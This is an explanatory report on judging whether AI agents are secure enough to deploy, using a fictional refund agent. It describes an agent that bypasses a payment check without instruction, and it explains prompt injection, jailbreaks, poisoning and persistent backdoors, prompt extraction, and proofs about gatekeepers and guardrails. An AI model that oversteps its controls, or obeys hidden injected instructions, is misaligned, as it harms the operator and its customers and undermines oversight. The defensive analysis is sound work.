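# Deciding whether an AI system is secure enough to use

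## AI systems, the attacks on them and a worked example

An AI system is secure to the extent that it keeps doing what its owners intend while somebody is trying to make it do something else. Anyone who uses such a system has to judge whether it is secure enough for the job. This judgement comes up often because businesses and their customers are rapidly deploying agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as producing text. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) noted this rapid deployment for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary guidance on computer security.

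The decision usually falls to people who did not build the system. A department wants the tool, a security team reviews it, and a senior manager answers for the loss if the review was wrong. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announced draft guidance on technology risk, puts AI in the same portfolio as privacy, supply chains and ordinary cybersecurity. The draft's method is to express each risk in financial, mission or reputational terms, so that executives can compare it with the other things they worry about. That is sensible, but it presupposes that somebody can supply the estimate. The company that trained the model knows what went into it and has little idea what a given customer will connect it to; the customer is in the opposite position. Nor is it settled who owes what to whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), reporting on a meeting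 of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things that still need clarifying. (NIST's recent documents write "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones wrote AI.)

Decision-makers have to rely on several kinds of evidence. Developers publish test results, and suppliers can document where their data and software came from. The deployer can pay people to attack the system before criminals do, and engineers can show which actions the system cannot take, whatever the model produces. No single score can establish that a system is secure enough to use. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating.

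### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. By itself it cannot send an email or see anyone's order history. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, data, tools, permissions and surrounding software, and those additions determine most of what an attacker stands to gain. The same model might draft product descriptions for a human editor at one company and have access to the payment account at another. A test of the model alone covers what the two systems share, but not the second system's access to the payment account.

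An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or issuing payments. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes a typical agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and varying degrees of discretion in using them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes the mechanism as a loop. The software sends the model a prompt, reads the output, carries out the action it names (such as looking up a record) and adds the result to the next prompt. It repeats these steps until the task is finished.

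People also use AI to attack and defend ordinary computer networks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, mainly covers these uses. Whether an AI system can itself withstand attack is a separate question.

### The refund agent

A fictional retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. It rents a language model from a developer and has written instructions that set out its refund policy. The agent reads and answers customers' emails, looks up orders in the retailer's database, and issues refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. Larger claims go to a member of staff.

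The retailer fears that the agent will pay refunds the retailer does not owe, or that it will disclose another customer's record, which includes a name, a home address and a list of purchases. The $200 ceiling applies to each refund but does not limit the number of refunds, so the retailer will have to set a separate limit on its total loss. Disclosure has no such natural ceiling, and the retailer cannot take back an address once it has been disclosed.

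The example is deliberately ordinary. It involves no dangerous knowledge or critical infrastructure, and a small shop could set up something like it. Yet strangers can write to the agent, and it can read private data and move money, a combination that makes agents hard to secure.

### Security, safety and reliability

Suppose the agent pays $150 to a customer who was not owed it. The email may have contained text written to make the agent pay, which would be a security failure because an adversary caused it. The agent may instead have confused two similar order numbers without any attack, which would be a reliability failure. More strangely, the agent may have bypassed a check in the payment software while working through a backlog of complaints, although neither the retailer nor an attacker had told it to.

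The last case is a matter of safety, in one of that word's many senses. NIST, NSA and CISA call it a control incident, in which the agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Under their definition of "uninstructed", an agent that follows an attacker's hidden text has acted on instructions, though from the wrong person, so the agencies do not treat that text as the primary cause of a control incident. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar boundary but catalogue the other side of it, leaving out inaccuracy and other failures that involve no adversary.

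The retailer loses $150 in every case, but the distinction between the cases matters because evidence for one property does not carry over to another. An error rate measured on a month of ordinary email predicts next month's errors fairly well, since next month's email will be much the same. It predicts very little about how often the agent will fail under attack, because an attacker searches for the unusual email that makes the agent fail and then sends it again. Protections carry over better than measurements do. If the payment software enforces the $200 ceiling, the limit applies whether the agent is confused or hijacked.

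### The main attacks

NIST is revising its catalogue of attacks. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin with Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce and Xander Davies, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The draft builds on the earlier editions and, according to NIST (2026), concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately. It provides a common vocabulary for later standards and sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues sorts them in much the same way and defines the attacks that a deployer is most likely to face.

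Prompt injection is the attack most relevant to the refund agent. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the system then acts for the attacker instead of its user or operator. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form, because the attacker need not be a user of the system. They also recognise a direct form, in which the user types the overriding text. An indirect attack often harms the user, who made an innocent request and doesn't know about the hidden instructions.

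The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form, through one channel. When an email arrives, the refund agent's software joins the retailer's instructions, the stranger's email and the result of the order lookup, in that order, into one text. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a continuation. An agent's loop makes this worse, because it adds every tool result to the sequence, and those results may contain more text that an outsider wrote.

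Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm separation. Developers instead mark untrusted text and train models to rank the operator's instructions above text from elsewhere. Both measures help, but the ranking is a learned tendency and can fail on inputs unlike those in training. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that existing defences did not protect fully against every technique, and they suggested designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

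The refund agent cannot ignore every request it reads, as a program that summarises documents could in principle, because its whole job is to act on requests in customers' emails. It has to respond to "please refund my order" but ignore a sentence that claims the retailer's authority, even though both may come from the same sender in the same paragraph.

A jailbreak is input from a user that makes a model produce what its developer's rules forbid, such as directions for building a weapon. The retailer has less to fear from jailbreaks than from prompt injection. A customer who gets the refund agent to write an obscene poem embarrasses the shop but takes no money from it. The techniques overlap, though, and an attacker can put a jailbreak inside a prompt injection.

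Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. The attacker inserts or alters some of the training data, perhaps to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker wants when it later encounters a chosen phrase. Developers gather training text from so many places that in most cases no single party controls all of it, and Vassilev and colleagues report that corrupting a relatively small portion may be enough. The retailer never sees this data, but if it later trains the model further on its own past correspondence, it will also be exposed to poisoning through that data, because customers wrote half of it.

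Extraction attacks get information out of an AI system, such as training text that the model has memorised, private material in its current input or the operator's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. Attacks can also extract details of the model itself. Researchers have used specially designed queries to work out some internal dimensions and one layer of parameters that the developers of commercial models had not disclosed. This mainly harms the developer, although knowledge of a model's internals can help with other attacks on it.

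The retailer's second fear, that the agent will disclose another customer's record, is also an extraction problem, but it has little to do with memorised training text. The record is in the order database, which the agent has permission to query. Much therefore depends on whether the lookup tool, which is ordinary software, will return an order that does not belong to the person who sent the email.

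Finally, an attacker can compromise the tools or suppliers on which the system depends. AI systems have the usual weaknesses of software built from other people's components, plus new dependencies such as third-party models, datasets and plugins. A supplier's model might already contain a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both further training by the buyer and additional safety training. An attacker could also reach the refund agent through the firm that maintains its order-lookup plugin. A malicious update to the plugin could feed the agent false order records, and every refund based on them would look correct in the agent's own logs.

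### Threat models and residual risk

No system can resist every attacker. A threat model states who the attackers are, what they want, what access and knowledge they have, and how much effort they can spend. The catalogue's categories help in writing one. Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' aims into disrupting the service, making it act against its purpose, obtaining private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. The two outcomes feared for the refund agent are examples of making it act against its purpose and obtaining private information. The retailer might also worry about an attacker who jams the agent with time-wasting requests on the busiest shopping day, but the example leaves that out.

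Attackers' access varies as much as their aims. Some can only send the system queries. Others control documents it will read, part of its training data, or the model's parameters. Their knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the system, including its parameters, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing about its internals. The most likely attacker of the refund agent has an email address and perhaps a genuine order for a cheap item. This person can learn from the agent's replies but cannot see the retailer's instructions or alter the training data. An employee of the plugin supplier has different access and may never need to send an email, so evidence that the agent withstands the first attacker does not show whether it would withstand the employee.

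A customer who lies and says that the parcel never came is harder to place in the threat model. The email contains no hidden instruction, a human clerk would face the same lie, and the retailer has presumably had some of this fraud for years. But the refund is not owed, and an agent that believes every such story will pay out more than a clerk who has begun to recognise the customer's name. Whether the lie counts as an attack on the AI system depends partly on how "attack" is defined, so it makes sense to write down the definition before counting successful attacks.

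Whatever protections the retailer chooses, some risk will remain, called residual risk. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a combination of how far a possible event threatens the system and how severe the outcome would be. They don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too heavily on the application. The retailer can use a catalogue of attacks to learn what might happen to its refund agent, but its managers have to decide how many wrong refunds they would tolerate, and whether they would tolerate even one disclosed address.

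## Why no single score or proof certifies an AI system as secure

Managers who have decided how many wrong refunds they would tolerate still need to know how many to expect. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a report from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that works on machine learning security, argues that no instrument can give them that number. The institute considers benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks developers use to compare models, a poor measure even of ordinary AI capabilities. Security is even harder to benchmark because it is an emergent property of a whole system, meaning that it depends on how the parts work together and nobody can find it by inspecting one of them.

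Suppose the retailer's order-lookup tool returns any order whose number it receives, which was fine while only staff used it. The email tool can reply to any address, which is harmless as long as the replies contain nothing private. Once a language model connects the two, a stranger who guesses order numbers may receive other people's home addresses. A tester who examined either tool alone might have found nothing wrong, and the model's benchmark score would be the same with or without the flaw. The institute also points out that a model can perform well on security tasks without being secure itself.

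### Penetration tests as a measure of badness

The institute compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998. The software industry then concentrated on buffer overflows (programming errors that let an attacker write past the end of a reserved block of memory) and on penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Most security people now talk about prompt injection and red teaming, which is roughly penetration testing for AI. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the institute, has made the underlying argument for twenty years.

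*Beyond the Badness-ometer* (McGraw, 2006) describes automated penetration tests as instruments whose dial runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". Failing a canned test shows that a program is in bad shape, but passing them all shows only that it passed those tests. McGraw wrote that such tests work well on networks, because engineers know how a network should be configured and can check whether it is, but work badly on custom software, which has no list of correct settings. An AI agent with its own instructions, tools and data is closer to custom software than to a network.

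A system's owner can test it and still miss serious weaknesses. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had tested its DIAOLS computer system extensively in-house before it invited teams from other intelligence agencies to attack it in July 1971. According to a history on the Multicians website, by the time the tests ended in August 1972, the attackers had penetrated the operating system so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal.

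McGraw's dial is a little unfair to good testers. In a mailing-list reply to the article, Nash (2006) accepted that penetration tests can never cover every possible attack, but argued that skilled testers keep up with the latest methods and so try the attacks that matter. McGraw mostly agreed, insisting mainly that penetration testing is a bad way to *start* on security. A month of failed attacks by a capable team is better evidence of security than a clean run of canned tests, though it still covers only what that team tried.

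Canned tests are also useful to buyers, who can't inspect a supplier's work. *Software Security* (McGraw, 2006) recommends them as a low bar for commercial products. If a product fails, the buyer can reject it or watch it closely. The retailer could use a published set of prompt injections in the same way. If the rented model obeys most of them, the retailer has found a serious weakness with little effort, but if it obeys none, the retailer still has most of the evaluation to do.

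### What the Orange Book and the Common Criteria certified

Governments have tried to do better than a badness-ometer by certifying products. The US National Computer Security Center (NCSC) published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983 and revised them in 1985 as a Defense Department standard. People called the standard the Orange Book because of its cover. Evaluators compared a product with written requirements and graded it from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a design specified in formal logic and proofs about that design.

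The NCSC's *Trusted Product Evaluations* defined a trusted system precisely but narrowly, as one that can process information of several classification levels at once, for users with different clearances, without violating anyone's access privileges. As Chokhani (1992) noted, the criteria concentrated on protecting information from disclosure and system resources from modification. They mainly covered whether the system enforced its own access rules. They did not cover whether an authorised user could be talked into handing over a file, which is the main security problem for an AI agent. The refund agent has permission to read the order database, and an attacker tries to misuse that permission without breaking any access rule.

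People argued about how the grades were used. Schafer, who helped develop the criteria, wrote a personal account of their use and misuse, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) made the general point that anyone who calls a system secure assumes some criteria, whether or not they state them.

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the Orange Book in the late 1990s, require the supplier to provide a security target, a document that sets out what the product protects, against which threats, and under which assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory then checks the product against that document at one of seven assurance levels. A higher level means a more thorough check of the target's claims, but it does not widen them. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 against a protection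 profile (a reusable set of requirements) that assumed a non-hostile and well-managed community of users. Many owners of Windows 2000 connected it to the internet, where that assumption was false.

The certificates were honest records of real work, and anyone who read the security target could find out exactly what that work covered. But a similar certificate could accurately describe the refund agent as strongly resistant to prompt injection on the assumption that no hostile stranger writes to it.

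### Why no observation shows that a system is secure

More testing or more years of use cannot close this gap completely. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system that nobody has broken may still have a flaw that someone could find later.

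Herley argues that this asymmetry also weakens claims that something is *insecure*. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove the password is safe, but a critic who predicts that somebody will eventually guess it can never be proved wrong unless the prediction includes a date.

A claim that a security measure is sufficient can be refuted by one break of a system that has it, but a claim that the measure is necessary can't be refuted in the same way. That would take a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure, and nobody can identify such a system. New attacks therefore keep adding measures to the list of security advice, and no observation ever justifies removing one. Herley gives the example of advice to use a different password for every account. A person who followed it for 100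 accounts, with passwords of 40 random bits each, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. A retailer that adds a line to its agent's instructions after every reported attack can likewise accumulate instructions that it never finds grounds to remove.

A formal proof can't certify that an AI system is secure, because it starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Engineers can check that the system meets its design goals, but an attacker may do something those goals didn't cover.

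Even comparing systems with and without a protection may not show whether it works. Herley notes that if an attack succeeds against one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a protection made any difference. Similar outcomes in both groups would not show that the protection is worthless, because it may matter only in an event that has not yet happened, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks.

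His argument, however, applies only to claims with no time period and no stated conditions. Suppose the retailer predicts that attackers who cannot see the agent's instructions will obtain fewer than five refunds in their next 10,000 emails. That prediction could turn out to be false, so evidence can count for or against it, and statisticians can calculate how strongly a run of failed attacks supports it. The retailer still could not call the agent secure without qualification.

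### Why key length does not carry over

Cryptographers routinely put numbers on security. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. An attacker who could try a billion billion keys per second would need more than five trillion years, on average, to find the right one.

The number is meaningful because guessing a key is a very simple kind of attack. Every guess takes about the same amount of work, and with a good cipher the attacker learns nothing from a near miss, because a key with one wrong bit fails as completely as a key with every bit wrong. But an attacker of a language model can learn from failed attempts. The refund agent replies in plain English, and a refusal that lists the missing evidence hints at what to put in the next email. Nobody has found a unit of work for prompt injection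 that corresponds to trying one key.

Even for ciphers, key length measures security only against guessing the key, and somebody who finds a flaw in the cipher doesn't need to guess. When NIST was choosing a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, the designers of a candidate called DFC offered what they called provable security. Their proof covered some forms of attack within a certain mathematical model. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* of that competition describes how other researchers then used attacks from outside the model against ciphers of this type, including reduced versions of DFC. The designers acknowledged that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability" but maintained that it still added something, and they seem right on both points.

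A test can also measure the wrong property precisely. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of 12 studies of encryption keys derived from biology, found that several treated passing randomness tests as evidence of strength. Such tests show that an output looks random, but so do the digits of pi, which anyone can compute. The audit coded 24 security claims in those studies and judged none fully supported, often because the researchers had not said who the attacker was.

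The attacker's effort is a more promising measure for systems in general. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University had students try to break into a computer system. The times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. If so, a system that had survived three hours was no more likely to survive the fourth than it had been to survive the first. The average is specific to those students and that system, and experts might have needed much less time. Still, unlike a pass mark, it gives a buyer a rough idea of how long one kind of attacker takes.

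### Vassilev's extension of Gödel's theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that the gap can never close. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's catalogue of attacks, published such an argument, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026). NIST announced this proof as support for continuous monitoring. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from acting on forbidden prompts, and Vassilev concludes that any finite set of them will let some prompt through.

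The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1974, Gregory Chaitin gave a version about the length of computer programs. Vassilev's 2025 manuscript adapts this version and contains the full proofs.

Vassilev starts with a policy and the set of all prompts it blocks, which he argues is infinite. He adds a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement and its proposed proof only if the proof is valid. The theorem centres on the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*," where *x* is a blocked prompt and *n* is a number. This means that *x* is so irregular that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print it.

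There are infinitely many blocked prompts, but only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many blocked prompts therefore need a program of more than *n* bits. A search program could go through every blocked prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs more than *n* bits, then print that prompt and stop. This program, including the checker, might take 80,000 bits, and *n* might be one million, which takes another 20 bits to write. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 80,020 bits would have printed a prompt that provably needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker can never accept a proof of any of these statements even though infinitely many of them are true.

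The theorem is mathematically sound, given a checker that accepts only valid proofs and a way to list the blocked prompts. But the unprovable truth concerns the shortest program that prints a prompt the policy already blocks, and a guardrail doesn't need that information to work. For example, if a crude filter blocks every message containing the word "refund", anyone can check instantly whether it blocks a given message. The theorem still applies to this filter, because nobody can prove how compressible most of the blocked messages are.

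Vassilev illustrates his "truth" with a more relevant statement, that *x* is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable. But his proof does not show that even one statement of this kind is unprovable, so his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem.

Vassilev's theorem has no condition on which prompts guardrails must let through. It therefore holds even for a filter that blocks every prompt, because the set of blocked prompts is still infinite, yet nothing gets past that filter. Such a filter is useless, so any theorem that guardrails must fail has to include a condition about usefulness, stating which prompts they must allow.

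Vassilev's argument that the set of blocked prompts is infinite has a related weakness, because it assumes that harmful prompts are blocked, which is what a security assessment needs to find out. Vassilev takes the longest blocked prompt, adds a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it, and observes that the longer prompt is still adversarial. He then counts it as blocked by the policy. But a filter that stops the original may well miss the padded version, and attackers rely on that.

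The manuscript also has a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. This version covers the case where short programs can print every blocked prompt. The statement about *x* is then false for every *x*, so the checker correctly does not prove it. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case, even though it produces no unprovable truth.

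None of this suggests that guardrails are robust. Vassilev's manuscript cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded at a nearly perfect rate. That result is a much better reason to distrust guardrails than the theorem, and evidence like it is enough to support the practical advice. In its June 2026 statement, NIST rejected the "one and done" approach to security and reported Vassilev's alternative: red teams that keep looking for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

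For the refund agent, that goal is harder to reach than the $200 ceiling suggests. A prompt that works once may work forty times, which could justify spending $5,000 to find it when a single refund would not. NIST also warns that attackers soon reuse a weakness found at one company against others that share it. The retailer rents a model that many other firms also rent, so someone may already have paid to find a prompt that works. Continuous updating also makes evaluation harder, because every update changes the system that was last tested.

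### What Pérez-Acle proved about gatekeepers

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) includes the usefulness condition that Vassilev's argument lacks. In the paper, an AI assistant submits short programs to a gatekeeper, which must judge each one by its code before letting it run. The rule is "never do X", where X in the running example is opening a safe. The gatekeeper may take as long as it likes, but it may admit a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether any fixed set of checking rules can admit every safe program and no unsafe one.

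A violation is easy to prove in principle. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, those 5,000 steps are conclusive evidence that anyone can replay. It is harder to prove that a program will never open the safe. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that must solve a puzzle and then open the safe, where the puzzle is some other computation. The program opens the safe if and only if that computation finishes, so it is secure exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

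If the gatekeeper's rules could certify every harmless program of this kind, anybody could find out whether any given computation ever finishes. They would run the computation while searching for a certificate that the matching safe-opening program is harmless. Eventually, either the computation would finish or the search would find a certificate, which would show that the computation never finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this question, known as the halting problem, for every computation, so no such complete set of rules can exist. Pérez-Acle credits this step to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

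The puzzle can be a familiar one. One of the paper's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. In his tests, the program ran for up to a million steps and never opened the safe. A gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as safe.

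Confidentiality is harder to check. Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it publishes exactly the same sequence whichever of two secrets it receives. Even if the two outputs have matched so far, the next items may differ. Some leaks cannot be confirmed either. If one run has published something and the other has not, the second may be about to publish the same thing, and an observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether it will. Similarly, an observer cannot confirm that every request will eventually receive an answer, or that a pending request never will.

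Real systems have time limits, which make it possible to check a program by running it. If a program may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no harm). Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be substantially faster in the worst case. For any checker, an adversary can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then takes the harmful action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives with time to spare is therefore wrong. When Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight simple checkers, only the one that used the entire time budget was right, and the other seven failed at every budget he tried.

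This obstacle hardly ever appears by chance, though an adversary can produce it at will. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within their first few steps. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs at the greatest length tried, but a 128-step test missed none at any length.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The theorem rules out perfect sorting, which a gatekeeper seldom needs. It still allows a gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program, since a gatekeeper could refuse everything. Pérez-Acle therefore separates the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, *O*, from the larger set *P* of all programs that it may admit without breaking the rule. A gatekeeper that always gives a verdict can do its job exactly when there is a list *A* that includes everything in *O* and nothing outside *P* (*O* ⊆ *A*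 ⊆ *P*), and whose membership a machine can always decide.

The Linux kernel already accepts small extension programs only after a component called the eBPF verifier has established that they are safe. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs, and a simple safe list can reject many. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on tiny model programs with a fixed number of internal states, the simplest safe list admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A runtime monitor doesn't need to predict what a program will do, because it intercepts the forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

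His impossibility results apply only if the agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must also concern what the program visibly does, and every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. A coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts may come close to meeting these conditions. The refund agent does not, because it only proposes an order number and an amount, and ordinary software can compare the amount with $200 in a fraction of a second.

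The refund agent is a difficult case because of another simplification that Pérez-Acle acknowledges, which is that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm. "Pay more than $200" is such an event, but "pay a refund that is not owed" depends on whether a parcel was delivered, which nobody can determine by reasoning about the agent's code.

The retailer can still list the conditions for automatic payment. The payment software might pay only when the sender's address matches the order, the courier has recorded a return, the amount is at most $200 and nobody has refunded the order before. Software can check each of these conditions regardless of what the model outputs, and staff would review every other claim. A customer whose parcel was really lost would then have to wait for that review, and the retailer would have to decide whether it was obliged to pay that customer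 at once.

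## Stating what the system must withstand and how much loss is tolerable

The retailer can't test whether its refund agent is "secure enough", because nobody has said what result would count as failure. It needs a security claim, which is a testable statement that a given system will keep a given loss below a given level against a given attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine learning, warns that without a threat model a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the retailer doesn't specify the attacker, it can dismiss any successful attack as more trouble than a real customer would take, and a tester can refute any claim by bribing a member of staff.

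For the refund agent, the claim might read:

> The refund agent, in the version and configuration recorded on 1 December, must withstand an outsider who controls 10 customer accounts, sends up to 1,000 messages a month, knows the design and adapts his messages to the replies. The agent must pay him no more than $2,000 a month in refunds that the retailer does not owe, and it must never disclose another customer's record to him. The retailer requires 95% confidence that the refund limit holds.

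### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A security claim needs to specify the model's version and configuration. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the same automated attacker against several models, allowing it 150 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted every try in 3 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 87, so "Gemini resists prompt injection" would be false of the first model and roughly true of the second. The researchers had switched off the defences that run outside the model, so neither figure describes a system that has them on.

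The claim also has to name the assets, which here are the retailer's money and its customers' records. If it mentioned only money, an agent that emailed the whole customer list to a stranger would pass. The claim must define loss as well. Here, every refund the retailer doesn't owe counts, whether the attacker gets it through hidden instructions or by lying about a lost parcel, so testers don't have to argue about which tricks were attacks on the AI.

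A loss limit with no period is useless, because even a small monthly loss eventually exceeds any fixed sum. The length of the period also matters, because a limit of $24,000 a year allows the same annual loss as $2,000 a month but would let the agent lose all $24,000 in one weekend.

A tolerated loss of $2,000 a month could be an average or a ceiling. If each of the 1,000 messages independently has a 1% chance of winning $200, the attacker takes $2,000 in an average month but exceeds that in about 42% of months. To keep him within the limit in 95% of months, the chance would have to fall to about 0.6%. The messages also aren't really independent, because the attacker adapts. If his 300th message works and he can repeat it, the remaining 700 could bring in $140,000. The claim therefore limits dollars per month rather than the success rate per message.

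The confidence level describes the strength of the evidence, not the months the claim covers. If the claim required no particular confidence level, three failed attacks would support it as well as three thousand. At 95% confidence, an agent that was worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The number of attacks needed to reach that level is calculated using statistics.

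Software maintainers already write claims like these. The threat model of Apache Magpie, an open-source project, lists 36 claimed security properties and 17 disclaimers. Whoever sorts vulnerability reports identifies the attacker assumed in each report, then looks for a claimed property that the reported problem violates and a disclaimer that covers it. The maintainers tried this procedure on about 40 old items. After they narrowed three of the claims, it dismissed none of the problems that the project had fixed.

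### The attacker's access, knowledge and budget

The retailer's claim covers only attacks by an outsider with customer accounts, so attacks by the plugin supplier's employee need a separate claim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) records an attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Persistence is easy to forget, but an attacker who gives up after one email is much less dangerous than one who returns every month and learns from what nearly worked.

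The claim assumes that the attacker knows the agent's design. This may seem generous to a stranger with an email address, but an agent that withstands somebody who knows its design should also withstand somebody who doesn't. The assumption is usual in security research and goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies it to open-source agents, whose code, default settings and tool names anybody can read. The retailer's agent is not open source, but former employees could disclose its design, and attackers can often coax a model into revealing its instructions.

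Researchers are often just as generous with the attacker's budget, but a buyer has less reason to copy them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gave attackers large amounts of computing power because it tested whether a defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. The retailer does care how hard it is, because a thief will not spend $50,000 to steal $2,000. A supplier could truthfully quote any of three results from the DeepMind experiment. Gemini 4 Argon held out in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries, but in only 66 when the attacker could use its full budget of up to 320. It held out in all 100 against three weaker attacking models with 150 tries each.

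Product certifiers have long tried to describe effort more fully. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors that Common Criteria evaluators consider: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. PSA Certified (2022), a certification scheme for chips, uses nearly the same five. The retailer's claim is incomplete by that standard, because it gives the number of messages but not the attacker's skill or tools. It should probably add that the attacker may use any AI model on public sale.

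An attacker's access includes small details of the interface. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Earlier tests had assumed an attacker who asked each question once and used the answers unedited. When the researchers deleted repetitive passages from the collected answers, which took no further queries, the copy became significantly more accurate. The paper also argues that a single interface option can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. Its example is the ability to write the first words of the model's reply, which some suppliers offer and others have withdrawn.

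### Ways of setting the tolerated loss

The simplest method is a fixed limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the reference fraud rate for remote card payments at 0.13% for amounts up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. A payment company that stays within the rate may skip an extra identity check on payments that look low-risk. The regulation leaves companies little room to choose a flattering definition of the rate. The chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines it as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Money that the company later recovers still counts as lost, and auditors check the figures.

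A fixed limit is easy to check, but someone has to choose the number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They add that a limit on a narrower set of dangers should be stricter, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. The retailer's $2,000 limit, for example, covers only one attacker. If its managers could bear losing $6,000 a month and expected no more than three such attackers at once, $2,000 each would be about right.

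Another method is to require that the agent do no worse than the person or software it replaces. European transport regulators have a rule of this kind, GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The retailer may know how much its clerks lose to fraud, but the agent would have to match that figure while facing attacks that the clerks never faced. Clerks don't obey instructions hidden in an email, and nobody can try 1,000 phrasings on them in a month without making them suspicious. Ordinary fraud figures for the agent would therefore not show whether it meets the requirement.

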